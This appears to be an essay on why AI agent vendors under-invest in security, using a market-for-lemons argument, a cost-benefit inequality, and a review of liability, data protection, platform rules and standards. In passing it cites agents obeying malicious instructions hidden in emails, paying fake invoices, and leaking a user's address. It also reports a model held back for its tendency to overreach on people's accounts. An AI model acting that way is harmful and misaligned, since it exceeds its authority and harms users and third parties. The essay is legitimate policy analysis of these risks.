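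Anderson also used the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Suppose a safe agent is worth $30 a month to a buyer and an unsafe one $10, and half the agents on sale are safe. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $20 for either. A vendor that needs $25 a month to provide a safe agent can't sell it, so the safe ones disappear. Consumer agents fit this model fairly well, because a user can see within a day whether an agent books the right flight, but not whether it would follow a malicious instruction in an email.

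When early users bring in others, a vendor that delays its launch loses both the early users and the people they would have brought in. At Instinct's reported growth rate, a product that launches a week later has roughly half as many users on any later date, for as long as that rate lasts. Agents also become harder to leave, because after a few months an agent has memories of its user and connections to a dozen accounts that a rival would have to rebuild. Anderson thought it was rational for software companies in such markets to release early and fix security in later versions.

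Many controls also make the product slower or more annoying to use, and an agent that keeps asking for permission looks less capable than one that does the job without asking.

### Losses that fall on strangers

A vendor bears some of the harm its agent does, through refunds, bad publicity and lost customers. The user bears much of the rest, and some falls on people who never chose to use the agent, such as the buyer who came to Matt Robb's building for a keyboard and lost an evening.

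Another of the Meta employees used Muse on her own phone and was surprised when it reminded her to answer her sister, who had written on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service. As far as she remembered, the employee had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission to read notifications by default. That would explain the reminder, because encryption protects a message on its way between phones but not once the phone displays it in a notification. The employee could change her settings, but her sister could do nothing and may not have known that Muse was on the phone.

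Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that Muse may build up memories of its users' friends and relatives, who have no way to opt out. Any agent that reads mail will do some of this, because other people write most of what is in a mailbox. Meta also ran an internal experiment in which human contractors handled Muse's phone calls, and ended it after employees raised privacy concerns. In both cases, the people affected have no contract with the vendor or subscription they could cancel.

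### The vendor's calculation

These incentives can be put as an inequality. A vendor that considers only its own interests adds a control when

s × L > C + D

where L is the loss the control would prevent, s is the share of that loss the vendor would otherwise bear, C is the cost of building the control, and D is the profit on sales lost to delay and friction.

The following numbers are assumptions, not estimates for Muse or dots. Suppose an agent has 10 million users, and each year one in 1,000 suffers or causes a harm that costs somebody $500. The annual loss is 10,000 × $500, or $5 million. An approval prompt for messages to strangers would prevent 80 percent of that loss, so L, the loss prevented, is $4 million. The prompt costs $1 million to build, and the vendor loses $2 million in profit because some customers prefer a rival with fewer prompts.

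Adding the prompt would cost the vendor $3 million and prevent $4 million of harm. If the vendor bears 10 percent of the losses, it would save only $0.4 million, so it doesn't add the prompt. It would do so only if it bore more than 75 percent of the losses.

| Situation | Loss the vendor avoids | What the control costs it | Does it add the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor bears 10% of losses | $0.4m | $3.0m | No |
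| Vendor bears 80% | $3.2m | $3.0m | Yes |
| Vendor bears 10%, but rivals add the same prompt, so lost profit falls to $0.5m | $0.4m | $1.5m | No |
| Vendor bears 40%, and rivals add the same prompt | $1.6m | $1.5m | Yes |
| Vendor bears 10%, but another control prevents as much harm with no friction and costs $0.3m | $0.4m | $0.3m | Yes |

The fourth row suggests that moderate liability and a common rule can be enough together where neither would be alone. A common rule helps because a vendor no longer loses customers to a less careful rival.

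If the last row is right, vendors will build controls users never notice and neglect those that interrupt them. Muse fits this prediction reasonably well. Meta put a great deal of work into isolation and into keeping credentials away from the agent, neither of which requires the user to answer anything. By Robb's account, Muse could still give his address to a buyer without asking him. Meta's highest bug bounty is for a route from Muse into Meta's production systems, where the company would bear much of the loss. Such an escape could also expose many other people, so the bounty doesn't prove selfishness.

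The inequality assumes that the vendor knows L, but nobody has a good estimate of how often agents cause harm. Averages also hide rare disasters. One breach that exposed a million mailboxes could cost a vendor more than years of small refunds, which gives even a selfish company a reason to invest in the boundary between customers. The inequality also leaves out that the people who run these companies may care about harm they will never have to pay for.

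### Other explanations

Prompt injection has no complete fix, and a company that waited for one might never release an agent. That explains why attacks still succeed at a low rate. But vendors have also released agents with problems that engineers have known how to handle for years. Muse had access to Android notifications by default, and Claude Cowork users couldn't withdraw a folder permission in an old session.

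Users also dislike permission prompts, and some would turn them all off if they could, so a vendor that removes a prompt may be giving customers what they want. This explanation is persuasive, though it partly overlaps with the economic one, since friction reduces sales only because customers dislike it. But a preference for fewer prompts leaves out the third parties the agent deals with. It also doesn't explain why, as Michael and Roesner found, some products give users no way to request more prompts.

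Some of the trouble may come from fast and careless engineering in general. According to Paul, major technical and security incidents across Meta rose 40 percent in a year because of a surge in AI-written code and problems related to agents, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70 percent. A company with these problems could well release an insecure agent even if it had no competitors, although competition may be one reason it writes code so fast.

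### Evidence that vendors do hold back

Speed is probably not vendors' only concern, since Meta postponed Muse in April. Meta also published the agent's architecture, which helps outside researchers find faults in it, and fixed Wardle's flaw in the Mac app within a day. Quick repairs reduce the harm from an early release, although they can't retrieve an email that has already been sent. They also make early release more attractive, because a vendor that can patch a cloud product overnight loses less by shipping it with faults.

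Competition doesn't always stop vendors from delaying their work. OpenAI has done so more than once, which must have put it at some disadvantage. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and told the US government. It had also paused a large training run, which it says it restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. OpenAI also says that preparing Astra for release required stronger protection against unauthorised actions.

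The September decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. It was cautious in that it kept a model with a known tendency to overreach away from people's accounts. But it didn't delay the launch of dots, because an older model was available. An agent running on the older model could still be unsafe, though OpenAI limited the exposure by starting with Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and with organisations whose administrators chose to enable the beta.

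Customers can also restrain vendors by deleting their apps, which takes a few seconds. Forkast (2026) reports that 75 percent of users are uncomfortable with agents handling their money. If many people deleted Muse after a bad experience, Meta's share of the losses would be higher than the 10 percent assumed above. The download figures are cumulative, so they don't reflect deletions.

This evidence suggests that vendors invest heavily in some security controls and accept delay when the danger is large or delay has little downside, but give less weight to small, scattered harms to users and strangers.

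### Liability and terms of service

The most direct remedy is to raise s, the vendor's share of the losses, which contracts currently keep small. OpenAI's terms for US consumers have for years capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Meta's general terms contain almost the same cap. Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. If their agent paid a fake $2,000 invoice, they could recover the rest only if a court set the cap aside or the bank returned the money.

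A contract's liability cap doesn't bind people who never signed it, so a stranger harmed by an agent could sue for the full loss. Few will, because they would have to discover that an agent was involved, work out whose it was and prove the damage, and a loss such as a wasted evening is too small to justify a lawyer's fee.

Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred developers and users of AI systems from defending against a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable.

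American payment law protects customers well against thieves but was not written for agents. It normally limits a customer's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, with a similar limit for debit cards if the customer reports the problem quickly. However, a debit payment generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it. A bank could argue that this exception covers an agent, even one hijacked by a malicious email. The customer would reply that they gave access to a shopping assistant, not to the author of the email. If courts side with customers, banks will have to refund such payments and will demand better controls from agent vendors.

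The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable for damage from defective software, including the destruction of personal files, and victims do not have to prove negligence. It could cover an agent that wiped a user's photos, but probably not one that leaked their bank statements, because it excludes pure financial loss and breaches of privacy. Dots opened in Europe on 2 December, a week before the cutoff, although a substantial later change to its software may count as a new product. A separate AI liability proposal would have helped victims prove fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

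### Consumer and data protection law

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers about security. In 2020 it reached a settlement with the video service Zoom over false claims about encryption. A vendor therefore takes some legal risk if it describes its agent as safe, secure and private when it knows otherwise. But enforcement comes after the damage, and a vendor can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

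A 2020 FTC order, which followed the Cambridge Analytica affair, requires Meta to review the privacy risks of each new product before release and to report incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users. Meta would have to report the unfamiliar bank balances that employees posted about only if real data had leaked from at least 500 people. Outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews work, because Meta does not have to publish them.

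European data protection law gives strangers more protection. The General Data Protection Regulation covers anyone whose personal data a company processes, whether or not they are a customer. Its exemption for private household activity covers a person sorting their own mail, but not the company that provides the tool they use. Companies must report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, and fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Britain, where Muse is also available, has similar rules, and in January 2026 its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, stressed that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. These legal powers are strong, but a regulator has to learn of a problem before using them, and large cases tend to take years.

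The EU's Cyber Resilience Act addresses the buyer's ignorance more directly. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software products have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. They don't have to do this for a flaw that a researcher finds before attackers exploit it, like Wardle's. From December 2027, they must also design their products securely.

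### Rules set by platforms

Apple and Google can act faster than courts, and an agent that loses access to the app stores or to Gmail loses most of its customers. Google already requires an app that reads Gmail to pass a review, and usually a yearly security assessment if the data goes through the developer's servers. It also forbids these apps from using the mail for advertising or for training general AI models.

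These rules have gaps. Google classes the gmail.send scope as less sensitive than the scopes for reading mail, so an app that can only send mail needs no such assessment, even though users can't undo a sent message. People who install OpenClaw with their own Google credentials can generally skip the review because apps for personal use are exempt.

Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get explicit permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. This rule adds little for Muse, because Meta owns both the app and the AI. Muse topped the free-app charts in the US and Canada within weeks, so the app stores' review processes evidently didn't catch the faults that researchers and Meta's own staff found.

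Some websites penalize users for the agents they use. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. TechSpot reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site because, Amazon says, the agent did not identify itself properly. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Such pressure could fairly quickly lead vendors to have their agents identify themselves honestly. But as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, it can be hard to tell whether a platform is protecting its customers or excluding a competitor. Google has the same conflict of interest over Gmail, because it runs a rival assistant.

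### Standards

A standard can reduce what a vendor loses through delay and friction by getting every vendor to add the same control. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for advice on securing agents, and the next month it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and these projects began by gathering comments. The guidance may still influence liability, because a court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care can consider whether it followed recognised guidance.

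Work on securing agents is further ahead in payments. The FIDO Alliance, which is also standardising Google's payment protocol, started a working group on authentication for agents in April 2026, according to Forkast. Visa, Mastercard and American Express each have a competing scheme. Anderson's argument helps explain this progress, because card companies and their banks lose money directly when a payment is fraudulent. Nobody has a comparable stake in the messages agents send to strangers, and no equivalent scheme exists for them.

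The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could in principle bring the main vendors together. Its members include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Sharing this information could help all of them, because an attack that works on one company's agent often works on another's. So far the Forum has concentrated on severe dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, rather than on agents leaking personal information such as a home address. It can't compel its members to do anything, and if they adopted a rule that made their agents slower, vendors outside the Forum, such as Instinct, could compete by offering faster ones.

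A public security rating would help buyers tell safe agents from unsafe ones only if buyers could trust it. Anderson warned that when vendors pay for their own evaluations, they look for the most lenient evaluator. The economist Benjamin Edelman later found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, partly because dubious companies had the most to gain from having one. A rating for agents would need a tester that the vendor neither chooses nor pays, and that uses attacks the vendor hasn't seen.
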